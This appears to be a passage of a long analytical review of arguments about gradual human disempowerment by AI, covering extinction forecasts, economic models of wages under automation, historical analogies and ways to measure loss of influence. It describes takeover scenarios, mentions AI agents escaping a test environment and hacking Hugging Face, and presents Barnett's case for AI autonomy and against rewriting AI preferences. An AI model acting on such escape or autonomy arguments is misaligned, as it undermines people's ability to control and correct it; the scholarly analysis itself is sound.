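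Having no reason to protect people is different from having a reason to harm them. A factory may gain nothing commercially from keeping a river clean for the towns downstream, but it will do so if a regulator can fine it or shut it down. The production web is lethal only if its side effects are very large and regulation fails everywhere that matters. The companies' human owners also need breathable air, so the scenario is incomplete without an explanation of why they don't step in.

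### Critch's forecast

Critch's explanation, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), is that some people would accept the replacement of humanity, whether from selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or affection for AI. Critch calls this "successionism" and expects 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves human beings. These people would gain power as that economy grew, until they died too. On this account, AI systems could obey such people perfectly. The main evidence is Critch's impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way.

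Critch put the chance of humanity surviving the development of AI at about 15%. The forecast gave a 35% chance of extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and a 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth, then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. The last deaths on this second path would most likely come between 2040 and 2050. Critch confirmed in a discussion of the post that the two figures don't overlap, so the forecast implies that if humanity survives the first AGI systems, it still has about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out by the second path.

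That figure is extremely high for a process that needs so many steps. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. Critch's answer depends on the minority who would not gaining power quickly enough, and no one has measured whether they would. As Axios notes, there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

In July 2025, Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman presented several stories of AI-caused extinction as possibilities that people could avoid. One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a less precise estimate in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), which said that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". The estimate combines sudden and gradual routes.

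In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Chin complains that most descriptions of catastrophic AI risks are vague and don't trace each step from today's systems to the harm. The production web scenario traces more of these steps than most, but it still gives few between companies ignoring people and the planet running short of oxygen.

### Collapse from many smaller harms

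The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that does not require people to lose influence first. Her "accumulative hypothesis", in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), is that many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

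Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake news has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

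Some of these harms do reduce people's influence, since surveillance discourages dissent and manipulation corrupts elections. But the collapse could also happen in a society where people still voted, worked and gave AI systems their orders, because fragile power grids would fail there too. Kasirzadeh therefore predicts a loss of welfare without assuming that powerless people end up badly off. Kasirzadeh also predicts serious hardship before the final shock, which is absent from the production web scenario.

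Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection helps explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years of the pandemic. Jedlička's point about public resistance also applies, since frightened societies might repair their defences long before the last shock.

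### Groups that lacked influence

Many people and animals in history have had little or no say in what happened to them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, as cars and tractors replaced them. Horses owned nothing and couldn't bargain, so their number depended almost entirely on what people wanted them for.

The comparison with horses is a warning about losing economic relevance more than about losing influence, because horses had no influence to lose. It also suggests that a population can shrink without its remaining members being worse off. Many horses went to slaughter, but owners also bred fewer, and a horse kept for riding today probably has a better life than one that pulled a city cab in 1900. Similarly, the people left in Korinek and Stiglitz's shrinking human population would not necessarily be miserable.

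Young children also have no vote and earn nothing, but most people look after them well. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people could not keep owning AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, just as a two-year-old could not enforce property rights against adults. Yet a two-year-old can inherit a house and still own it at twenty, because other adults enforce the child's rights.

Children's main protection is that their parents love them. That protection sometimes fails, especially when children's work is profitable. In early nineteenth-century Britain, poor families needed money and textile mills had uses for small workers, so many children worked twelve hours a day or more. People could rely on similar affection from AI only if developers managed to create it and competition didn't remove it. Children also grow up and can repay or punish those who raised them, whereas people might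 depend on AI permanently.

The few people on North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have no influence over the Indian government. India still bans visits to the island and patrols the waters around it. This costs the government little, and India has no great use for the land.

In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Lakota Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. The treaty is a bad precedent for a human reservation on land that AI systems have come to value.

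Citizens have done well in some rich autocracies, such as Oman, but badly in others, such as Equatorial Guinea. If Oman's rulers spent oil money on welfare because they feared a revolt, then Omanis had some influence, and their success is only weak evidence that people with no influence would do well.

Lacking influence became dangerous for these groups only when someone stronger wanted what they had, or no longer had a use for them, and nothing else protected them. The premise is therefore most plausible for land and other things that AI systems might want, and least plausible for goods that are cheap to provide. Feeding everyone might take very little of a rich AI-run economy's labour and machinery, but leaving farmland alone would be expensive if its price had risen 93-fold.

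### Law and its enforcers

Skeptics can reply that law already protects the weak from the strong. Each of us is far weaker than everybody else combined, yet most people don't expect their neighbours to band together and rob them. Retired people keep their savings without being able to defend them by force. People could keep their land and shares in the same way, even if AI systems became much more powerful than humans.

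Laws need enforcers who have a reason to enforce them. A police officer who protects a pensioner's house earns a salary, may believe in the law, and owns property protected by the same laws. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people currently write, interpret and enforce the laws. If machines took over this work, whether they protected a pensioner would depend on how they were designed or who commanded them.

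Powerful AI systems might still want secure property rights out of self-interest. They would need to trade with one another, and taking people's land could make other owners fear for their own property. This gives people some protection, but only if the powerful see a threat to one group as a threat to themselves. The United States protected settlers' land titles while it took the Black Hills from the Lakota. A rule that excluded humans from property rights would be just as easy to understand, and AI owners might not feel threatened by it.

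The law could also stop protecting people. In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman imagine robots that win legal rights because people have befriended them and come to see owning them as slavery. The robots join the workforce and hold elected office, and people become a small minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels then replace crops because they are more profitable. People protest, but they are too few to change the law, and most starve.

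A commenter asked Critch how people could keep regulations in their favour without any economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. Critch hopes that industries which depend on living people, such as healthcare and agriculture, will grow strong enough to lobby on people's behalf. On this view, people need influence to keep laws in their favour, so law can't fully replace influence.

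The skeptics' reply would be much stronger if developers could build machines that enforced the law faithfully. Such a robot police officer would protect the pensioner's house even if nobody needed the pensioner. But it would enforce an eviction law just as faithfully, so the pensioner would still depend on whoever wrote the laws.

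## What rising living standards do and do not show

Several writers have applied the history of automation and rising living standards to AI. Some answer the structural arguments, but others discuss jobs, happiness or inequality, and one thinks people may well lose control of AI.

### Jobs, income and happiness

Epoch AI fairly summarizes the usual optimistic view before arguing against it. Since mass unemployment has never become permanent, most economists conclude that automation "typically creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys" and raises wages overall. If this holds for AI, firms will keep needing people and paying them well. That answers claims about economic relevance and welfare, but it doesn't address whether citizens could still change how their country is run or whether anyone could switch the AI systems off.

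Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the same record by scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, technology hardly improved, and population grew until most people earned just enough to survive. Once technology began improving quickly, firms could add machines much faster than the population grew. Labour became scarce, so wages rose along with output, which has grown about 20-fold in advanced countries. Machines that could do any job would end this scarcity. On this account, the past two centuries may be a poor guide to how people would fare when production is no longer short of workers.

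In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson compares AI with steam engines and electric motors, which gave the world "artificial strength". Physical strength used to bring people status and income, and machines made it much less valuable. Many people suffered in the process, but Stevenson writes that "few would argue that humans were not made better off".

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes the main difficulty with such comparisons. When machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too. Stevenson acknowledges the problem and does not claim that firms will keep needing people. She asks instead whether people would be happy and find meaning without work.

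Stevenson's evidence on happiness is encouraging. In Gallup surveys from 2019 to 2021, each doubling of a country's GDP per person goes with roughly the same gain in average life satisfaction. She sees no clear income beyond which more money stops helping, although other researchers have argued that there is one. But income is an imperfect guide even to welfare. The share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s, although the country has become richer. And in a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say that their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious.

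The gains from industrialisation also took a long time to reach ordinary people. Between about 1760 and 1840, a period known as the Engels pause, output per head grew in Britain while real wages hardly moved. A worker born at the start of this period could have reached the end of their working life before wages rose much. Stevenson warns that AI could repeat this pattern.

She also describes how factory laws and organised labour helped turn growth into better lives. Some of the prosperity that skeptics cite may therefore have depended on people's influence. The link between influence and prosperity is loose, since Parliament restricted children's factory work in 1833, when most workers could not vote. But it is still a reason to doubt that technology raises living standards by itself.

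Stevenson concludes that "the fear to take seriously is not that AGI will make us obsolete" but that society will be too slow to redesign its institutions. This answer is about welfare, and it assumes that people would still have enough influence to redesign those institutions, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### Who owns the robots

In December 2025 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about inequality in an automated economy. They argue that capital's need for labour has limited the concentration of wealth in the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. Robots that could do every job would remove this limit.

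Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for United States income before redistribution is currently 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise it to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. Because the rich tend to save more and invest better, it could keep rising.

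In January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* by asking whether it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". His reply is about welfare. He leaves open whether people would own or direct anything, and suggests that they needn't mind if they didn't. That is a judgment about harm, which economic statistics can't settle.

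Thompson also doubts that people would run out of work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Most of the workforce moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, including his own as a podcaster. He expects people to keep paying for art, conversation and company because other people provide them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model in which wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, provided that society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. This is a serious answer to the claim that people will lose their economic relevance. But these jobs would need customers or taxpayers with money to spend. If people's share of total spending shrank, as in relative disempowerment, they could all work for one another in a small part of the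 economy and have little effect on the rest.

Thompson dismisses the worry about inequality partly because he takes the loss of human control more seriously. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys its owners and today's property laws, and he thinks it more realistic that such AI would escape human control.

Trammell and Patel come closer than he does to answering the claim about influence. They consider the argument that workers gained political power because industry needed them, and would lose it once it no longer did. They reply that the ability to destroy things can also give people power. A worker whom nobody needed could in principle blackmail the rich by threatening to release a virus. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this, but they think a society could find a safer way to give everyone enough leverage to demand a say in its laws. They compare this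 to how people started going to the gym, rather than returning to physical labour, when work stopped keeping them fit.

This reply doesn't depend on living standards, so it addresses the loss of influence more directly than most replies do. But it describes something people could build that nobody has designed yet.

### AI as normal technology

Among the skeptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer the claim about control most directly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" (quoted on the blog ayjay).

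A guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* restates the argument that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, many steps after a new capability is invented. In World Bank slides of the same name, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. An AI system that improved its own design could not skip these stages, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it.

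Air traffic control shows how slow the last stage can be. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI's capabilities advance rapidly, so how well a new model performs shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view.

Their argument about safety is separate from their economic forecast, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. They argue that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough and does not look especially hard. They also expect people to remain economically relevant. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that most future jobs will consist of specifying tasks for AI and keeping it under control.

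This addresses the structural arguments directly, and it would be just as good an answer during a recession. But its two parts address different claims. The safety case is about controlling individual AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could keep that kind of control and still lose influence over society as a whole. The part that addresses influence is the claim that people can intervene at every stage. According to the structural arguments, competition will stop people from using those opportunities, or put them at too great a disadvantage if they do. Slow adoption would give people more time to act, but the air traffic example also suggests that institutions can be slow to fix problems that everyone recognises.

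The safety case looks less secure since AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, though one failure of containment is very far from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and say they do not know what will follow the period they describe. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual disempowerment would also start slowly, so a slow start fits it as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

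| Source | Welfare | Economic relevance | Influence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' usual view, as Epoch AI summarises it | Answers | Answers | Does not address | Does not address |
| Stevenson | Answers, if people share the gains | Allows that people may lose it | Assumes people keep it | Does not address |
| Thompson | Answers | Answers | Doubts that ownership matters | Thinks people may lose it |
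| Trammell and Patel | Worry about inequality | Expect people to lose it | Answer in part | Do not address |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not their main subject | Answer | Answer | Answer |

### Wages can rise before they collapse

Present prosperity is a weak test even of welfare and economic relevance. Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and suppose that machines take over the simpler ones first. Production needs every kind of task, so automating some makes work on the others more valuable, which raises wages. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. As more work is automated, the second effect overtakes the first and wages fall.

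With the numbers Korinek and Suh choose for their simulations, their formula for output becomes

*Y* = *A* / (*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*),

where *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the general level of productivity. The wage is the extra output from adding a little more labour. The table keeps capital at its starting value of 4.6, with *L* = 1 and *A* = 0.5.

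| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 |

Wages nearly triple, peak when machines can do about 58% of tasks, and then fall back to their starting level. The formula applies until machines can do about 82% of tasks, after which people and machines are interchangeable and the wage stays at 0.50. A worker at the 50% stage would have seen wages only rise, and output never falls at any stage.

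In practice people also invest, and more capital makes labour scarcer and raises wages. The outcome therefore depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario for AGI, machines learn to do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Kulveit and colleagues use a simplified graph based on these simulations.

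Other assumptions give more optimistic results. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they start to recover after about nine years because investment catches up and some tasks remain hard to automate. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages can peak after about ten years even when automation continues at its historical pace. Several years of rising wages would be consistent with nearly all of these scenarios.

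Epoch AI expects something similar over a longer period. AGI might speed up invention so much that wages keep rising for many years after it arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slowed, scarce resources would start to push wages down again.

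When wages collapse, workers lose economic relevance but not necessarily welfare. Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it receives all output and keeps getting richer after its wages collapse. Actual households differ enormously in wealth. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so a collapse in wages could ruin them even if average income rose sharply.

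### How much should growth change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an argument for disempowerment is right, and then sees a decade of economic growth. That growth was 90% likely if the argument is right and 95% likely if it is wrong.

Out of 1,000 worlds that fit this description, the argument would be right in 200, and 180 of those would have a decade of growth. It would be wrong in the other 800, and 760 of those would have a decade of growth. The argument would therefore be right in 180 of the 940 worlds with growth, so seeing that growth lowers the probability that it is right only from 20% to about 19%.

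Suppose instead that growth had only a 30% chance if the argument were right. Then 60 of the 200 worlds where it is right would have growth, as would the same 760 where it is wrong. The argument would be right in 60 of those 820 worlds, or about 7%.

The difference would widen over time. After five such decades, treated as independent evidence, the first argument would still have a 16% chance of being right, and the second less than 0.1%. The percentages are only illustrative, but growth always counts more heavily against an argument that made growth less likely.

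The structural arguments differ on this point. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would probably come with strong growth and "apparent prosperity", so growth is very weak evidence against it. They said this in January 2025, so it isn't an excuse invented after a forecast failed. Christiano likewise expects people to get richer for a while. (He also expects AI systems to make prosperity look better than it is, which would weaken the evidence further.)

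Growth so far also happened while firms still needed people, but these arguments mostly predict trouble after AI has replaced people in most kinds of work.

Skeptics still have a good point about early impoverishment. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes widespread hardship by 2040, and Drago and Laine predict that by default ordinary people will be unable to support themselves. If prosperity lasts while AI takes over more and more work, it will count heavily against forecasts like these. Past prosperity already counts against any general claim that machines make people poor. It may also be a reason to start below 20%, because many earlier critics of machinery were equally sure that their case was different.

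If defenders make their argument compatible with growth, they can't use growth as evidence for it either. And if high wages, low wages, booms and recessions would all fit the argument, people can predict very little from it. Defenders therefore need some way to test it other than living standards.

### What would test each claim

Kulveit and colleagues recognise the need to measure disempowerment and propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. The table sorts these measures by the kind of loss each would help detect. It also adds measures of welfare, which their list leaves out, and a direct test of whether people can still overrule AI systems.

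| Loss | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Food, housing and health among people who own little | They keep improving after AI does most work |
| Economic relevance | Labour's share of GDP, with AI's share counted separately; wages | Both hold up as AI becomes able to do most jobs |
| Influence | AI's share of major company decisions and popular culture; its role in lawmaking; whether democratic procedures still work | Voters and customers still win changes that firms or officials resist |
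| Control | The amount AI systems spend without supervision; whether people can stop or correct them | People regularly overrule AI systems at a bearable cost |

Counting AI's share of GDP separately matters because the usual accounts divide income between labour and capital, so a fall in labour's share would not show whether AI had replaced workers or landlords had raised rents. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses a related measure of whether capital is becoming self-replicating. If machines could build more machines without human help, production would no longer need workers, even if many people still had jobs.

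Korinek suggests watching for signs that AGI is approaching, including research breakthroughs (especially ones that automate AI research itself), the performance of new products, and the use of AI across the economy. Financial markets may also give some warning, since investors who expected AGI would probably bid up the shares of companies that stood to benefit, and interest rates might rise. These signs would help show when AI was close to replacing people in most work, though they wouldn't show that people had lost anything. Living standards after AI reached that point would be a much better test than living standards now.

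Loss of influence is the hardest kind to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand their laws, but tax codes were too complicated for most taxpayers long before AI. The share of company decisions that AI makes measures delegation, which isn't always a loss of influence. A board that lets AI choose its suppliers, and could easily change its mind, has lost none. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question. They also don't know how far these measures could move before people's influence was in serious danger. Unless someone sets those thresholds in advance, defenders of the argument can always say that the process is at an early stage, while skeptics insist that nothing has gone wrong.

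A better test would be to study conflicts, such as when a town votes to keep AI out of its primary schools against the wishes of the companies that sell it. Researchers could follow hundreds of such decisions and record how many take effect. If AI is eroding people's influence, the share that take effect should fall, even where incomes are rising.

The success rate could change people's minds much more than growth does. Suppose the rate has an 80% chance of halving within ten years if the argument is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Someone who thought the argument had a 20% chance of being right would raise that to 50% if the rate halved and lower it to about 6% if it didn't. Other causes, such as a change in the courts, could also reduce the rate, so researchers would need to compare places that had adopted AI to different degrees.

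Narayanan and Kapoor's view also needs a test. People may have many chances to intervene, as they argue, but those who do may still lose out to competitors, as structural arguments claim. One test would be whether hospitals, banks and ministries that insist on human approval lose customers or funding to those that don't, and whether these losses grow as AI improves.

### Unemployment and delegation

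The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). A rate that low counts against any claim that AI has already made most American workers unnecessary. But it measures only how many people want a job and can't find one, not what jobs pay.

Pay could matter more than employment. Economists often point out that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, because even if AI did every job better, more would be produced by using it where its lead was greatest. Epoch AI accepts this but notes that comparative advantage doesn't keep wages above any particular level. People can nearly always find work if they accept low enough pay, so unemployment could stay low while wages fell below the cost of living.

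Anthropic has estimated how much of its AI research and development work it delegates to Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

This shows rapid delegation to AI in the field that most affects what future AI will be like. It does not show that people have lost control, because supervisors who can still stop Claude, correct it or take back the work control it in the ordinary sense. It also does not show that the public has lost influence, since most people had no say in Anthropic's research when humans led all of it.

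The two figures could easily change independently. Claude's share of the work could reach 90% while unemployment stayed at 4%, and neither figure would measure whether Anthropic's researchers could still do the work without Claude. The company could find out by having some teams work without Claude for a month and measuring how far they fell behind.

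## Whether losing influence is a harm to people who live well

Suppose tests like these showed that people were losing their say over their towns and governments while their health and incomes kept improving. A skeptic could accept the results and still ask whether anyone had been harmed. Ben Thompson hinted at this reply when he doubted that it would matter who owned the robots. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has developed it much further.

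### A peaceful loss of power

In an April 2024 comment on Dung's paper, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" was vague. It could cover a world in which people received less than 1% of all income but had a high standard of living.

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but people and AI systems coexist and cooperate. He would not call disempowerment peaceful if AI systems stole people's wealth or heated the atmosphere until everyone died.

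This definition excludes poverty and extinction. Barnett could therefore be right that a peaceful shift would be good, even if a real one would probably not stay peaceful. His argument has both factual and moral premises, which can be doubted on different grounds.

| Premise | Kind | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| People can gain from trade with AI systems while their share of wealth falls | Factual | AI systems may bid up the price of land and energy |
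| AI systems with legal rights will have good reason to pursue their goals peacefully | Factual | They may be strong enough to do without the law |
| Advanced AI systems will have minds like those we already care about | Partly factual | They may have no experiences at all |
| What a mind is made of does not affect how much it matters | Moral | People may owe more to their own kind |
| A group's share of power matters only through its effects on individuals | Moral | Having a say may be valuable in itself |

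Barnett defended the first premise in a January 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that the world is not zero-sum, so AI systems can gain power without taking anything from people, and both sides can profit from trade. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would have property, as retired people do now. Turner then asked whether AI systems would end up owning all the capital if they earned better returns on it. AI systems might own nearly all of it while people's holdings still grew, as in the earlier example of two pools of wealth.

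Gains from trade do not guarantee that people stay well off, because AI systems could outbid them for land. A tenant who gets good prices at every shop in town can still lose her flat to a newcomer who offers the landlord more rent.

### Minds that might matter

Barnett claims that people would come to no harm, and his moral premises lead him to add that the change could be good. He compares AI systems to children. Most people are glad to see children grow up, become independent and perhaps gain power, and he sees no reason to treat an equally sophisticated AI differently just because it runs on silicon.

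Barnett also imagines parents who order a genetically engineered child to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse, but if it develops wishes of its own, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips, its owners can have its mind rewritten. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks much work on AI alignment treats AI systems in a similar way.

The comparison depends on what AI systems are like. Guillaume Corlouer, a reader of Barnett's post, pointed out that an AI might plan and perceive without being conscious, and that preferences without consciousness might not matter. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, so he cares less whether AI systems feel pleasure or pain as people do. Another reader observed that training shapes what AI systems want, and suggested that Claude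 3.5 Sonnet would sign any legal rights it had over to Anthropic if asked.

Moral views about who deserves resources could also undermine the assumption that people will keep living well. In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud imagines a family living in great luxury on one acre, outside an economy they no longer contribute to. The same land and energy could run perhaps millions of virtual minds that some consider more deserving. In time, the government or others in the economy come to see the family as "criminally decadent."

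Barnett wants laws that maximise the welfare of people and AI systems together. If the virtual minds had preferences as strong as the family's, adding them up would seem to favour taking the family's acre. He could reply that secure property makes everyone better off in the long run, but then the family's safety would depend on that being true. The more firmly someone believes that AI minds matter as much as human ones, the less their moral view by itself protects people's land.

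### What happened to the English aristocracy

Barnett takes his main historical example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who used it in May 2024 to support a gloomier conclusion. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. One or two centuries later, they were at best a minor force. Millidge was answering people who expect humanity to stay in charge of an AI economy because humans will own the capital.

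Millidge gives several reasons why ownership was not enough. The new wealth came from factories, mines and railways, and much of it went to the people who started them. Landowners knew what a field would yield but not which cotton mill would succeed. Even those who invested in the right companies usually knew far less about them than the managers did.

Duvenaud drew the same lesson in the interview with Wiblin. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on "this giant new source of wealth."

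Barnett looks at individual aristocrats instead of the aristocracy as a class. Many invested in industry and did well. Others kept their estates and often lived as comfortably as before, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose a class starts out owning everything, and its wealth grows by 0.5% whenever the economy grows by 1%. When the economy is 100 times larger, the class is 10 times richer (100^0.5), but its share has fallen to 10%. Millidge warns that even a small leak of wealth to newcomers will eventually dilute the old owners, but how fast this happens depends on the size of the leak. If the class's wealth grew by 0.99% for each 1% of growth, it would still own about 95% of the economy after the same hundredfold growth.

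Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used probate records, which list what people leave when they die, and found that the wealth of hereditary peers began to decline only after the First World War. According to The Conversation's summary of the research, *The British aristocracy*, the peers' average wealth was over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and about £5 million later.

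The peers had lost much of their political power by then. The Reform Act of 1832 weakened their hold on the House of Commons, and the Parliament Act of 1911 ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Yet peers were, on average, about as rich in 1911 as they have been at any time since 1858. As Millidge says, they had lost influence despite their wealth, though as Barnett says, this loss had not yet made them poor.

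The peers' later losses are harder to interpret. Duvenaud's impression that aristocrats ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms" seems too mild for a fall of about three-quarters, and Barnett's account leaves the fall out. In 1909 the Lords tried to block a budget that taxed land, and the top rate of tax on large estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. These facts suggest, but don't establish, that the peers lost their wealth because they had lost their veto.

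But Bond and Morton found that peers' share of wealth shrank along with that of the rich in general, and that tax avoidance played a larger part than historians had thought. A family that gave its money away before the owner died would look poorer in the records than it was. The figures also include bankers and brewers whose families had only recently joined the peerage. The peers' history therefore fits the theory that influence protects wealth but doesn't establish it. Even after the decline, peers were still very rich, with an average of £5 million.

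Millidge and Barnett disagree about the facts less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect most people to live better during the transition to an AI economy, and Millidge thinks a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord several centuries ago. Millidge still wants to prevent the loss of control, whereas Barnett thinks it could be welcome.

### Where the comparison fails

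England is a favourable example. French aristocrats lost land, and sometimes their lives, in the revolution that began in 1789, and Russian aristocrats lost nearly everything after 1917. A group that knew it was about to lose power could not count on faring as well as the English aristocracy did.

The factory owners and voters who replaced the aristocrats were also human and needed the same air, food and medicine, so aristocrats could still live in a society that served its new rulers. They could also marry into newly rich families, take jobs and vote. Barnett suggests that people could adapt to AI in a similar way by uploading their minds to computers, but nobody knows how to do this or whether the result would be the same person.

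Another difference favours humanity. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that other classes caught up with the aristocrats by earning wages, and that AI systems probably could not, because competition among copies would push their pay down to their running costs. People would also be more likely to use AI systems that served them than to pay extra for independent ones.

Barnett replied that former slaves had gained some independence through paid work, even though most started with nothing. He thought AI wages might stay above running costs for a while because capital is now plentiful compared with labour. He suggested that GPT-4o could have earned about $20 a month if it had owned itself, enough to pay for its own hosting with perhaps a little left over. He also described several ways independent AIs might arise. Developers might fail to give an AI the goals they intended,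 or someone might create an independent AI on purpose, as people have children. An AI loyal to a billionaire might also keep running after its owner's death and pursue what it thought the billionaire would have wanted.

The English aristocracy also had power that it should not have had. Most people think its decline was good mainly because millions of ordinary people gained a say in how they lived. Humanity's loss of influence would be good for the same reason only if AI systems could benefit from having a say of their own.

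### Humanity's potential

Kulveit and colleagues consider losing influence an enormous loss of human potential even if people live comfortably, and Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of that potential. The loss might be that the future will contain less of value if people do not choose it. Choosing might also be valuable in itself, so that a future somebody else picked would be worse even if every life in it went just as well.

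A welfarist, who thinks that only how well lives go ultimately matters, can treat the first version as a forecast and dispute it. Barnett did this in February 2025 in his *Quick takes*, a series of short posts, arguing that even if AI caused human extinction, an AI civilisation might fill the galaxy with valuable lives. The deaths of eight billion people would, he wrote, be "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale." If he is right, a future in which people survived and lived well, but did not decide where civilisation went, need not involve any loss of value. The definition of existential risk that Bales quotes from Bostrom is compatible with this view, since it refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI systems.

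David Mathers, a commenter, objected that one strand of this reasoning seemed to make genocide acceptable if the victims' replacements were happier or more numerous. Barnett replied that he would regard human extinction as a devastating tragedy, and that he was denying only that it would destroy all future value.

In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud answered that people can decide who should choose the future without first settling which future is best. People who remain in charge can still create AI successors if they come to believe that these would be wonderful. If the outcome depends on competition instead, the universe might go to beings that "just like growth for growth's sake", which hardly anyone would endorse. Wiblin objected that a future could be good even if no human endorsed it, either because value does not depend on what people think or because AI systems' own preferences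 count. Duvenaud called this a "weird corner case", since a world in which people had died out would probably have gone wrong in other ways too.

That response is less convincing when people are alive and comfortable, but influence is still insurance for anyone unsure which future would be best. A welfarist can value it for that reason without thinking it good in itself.

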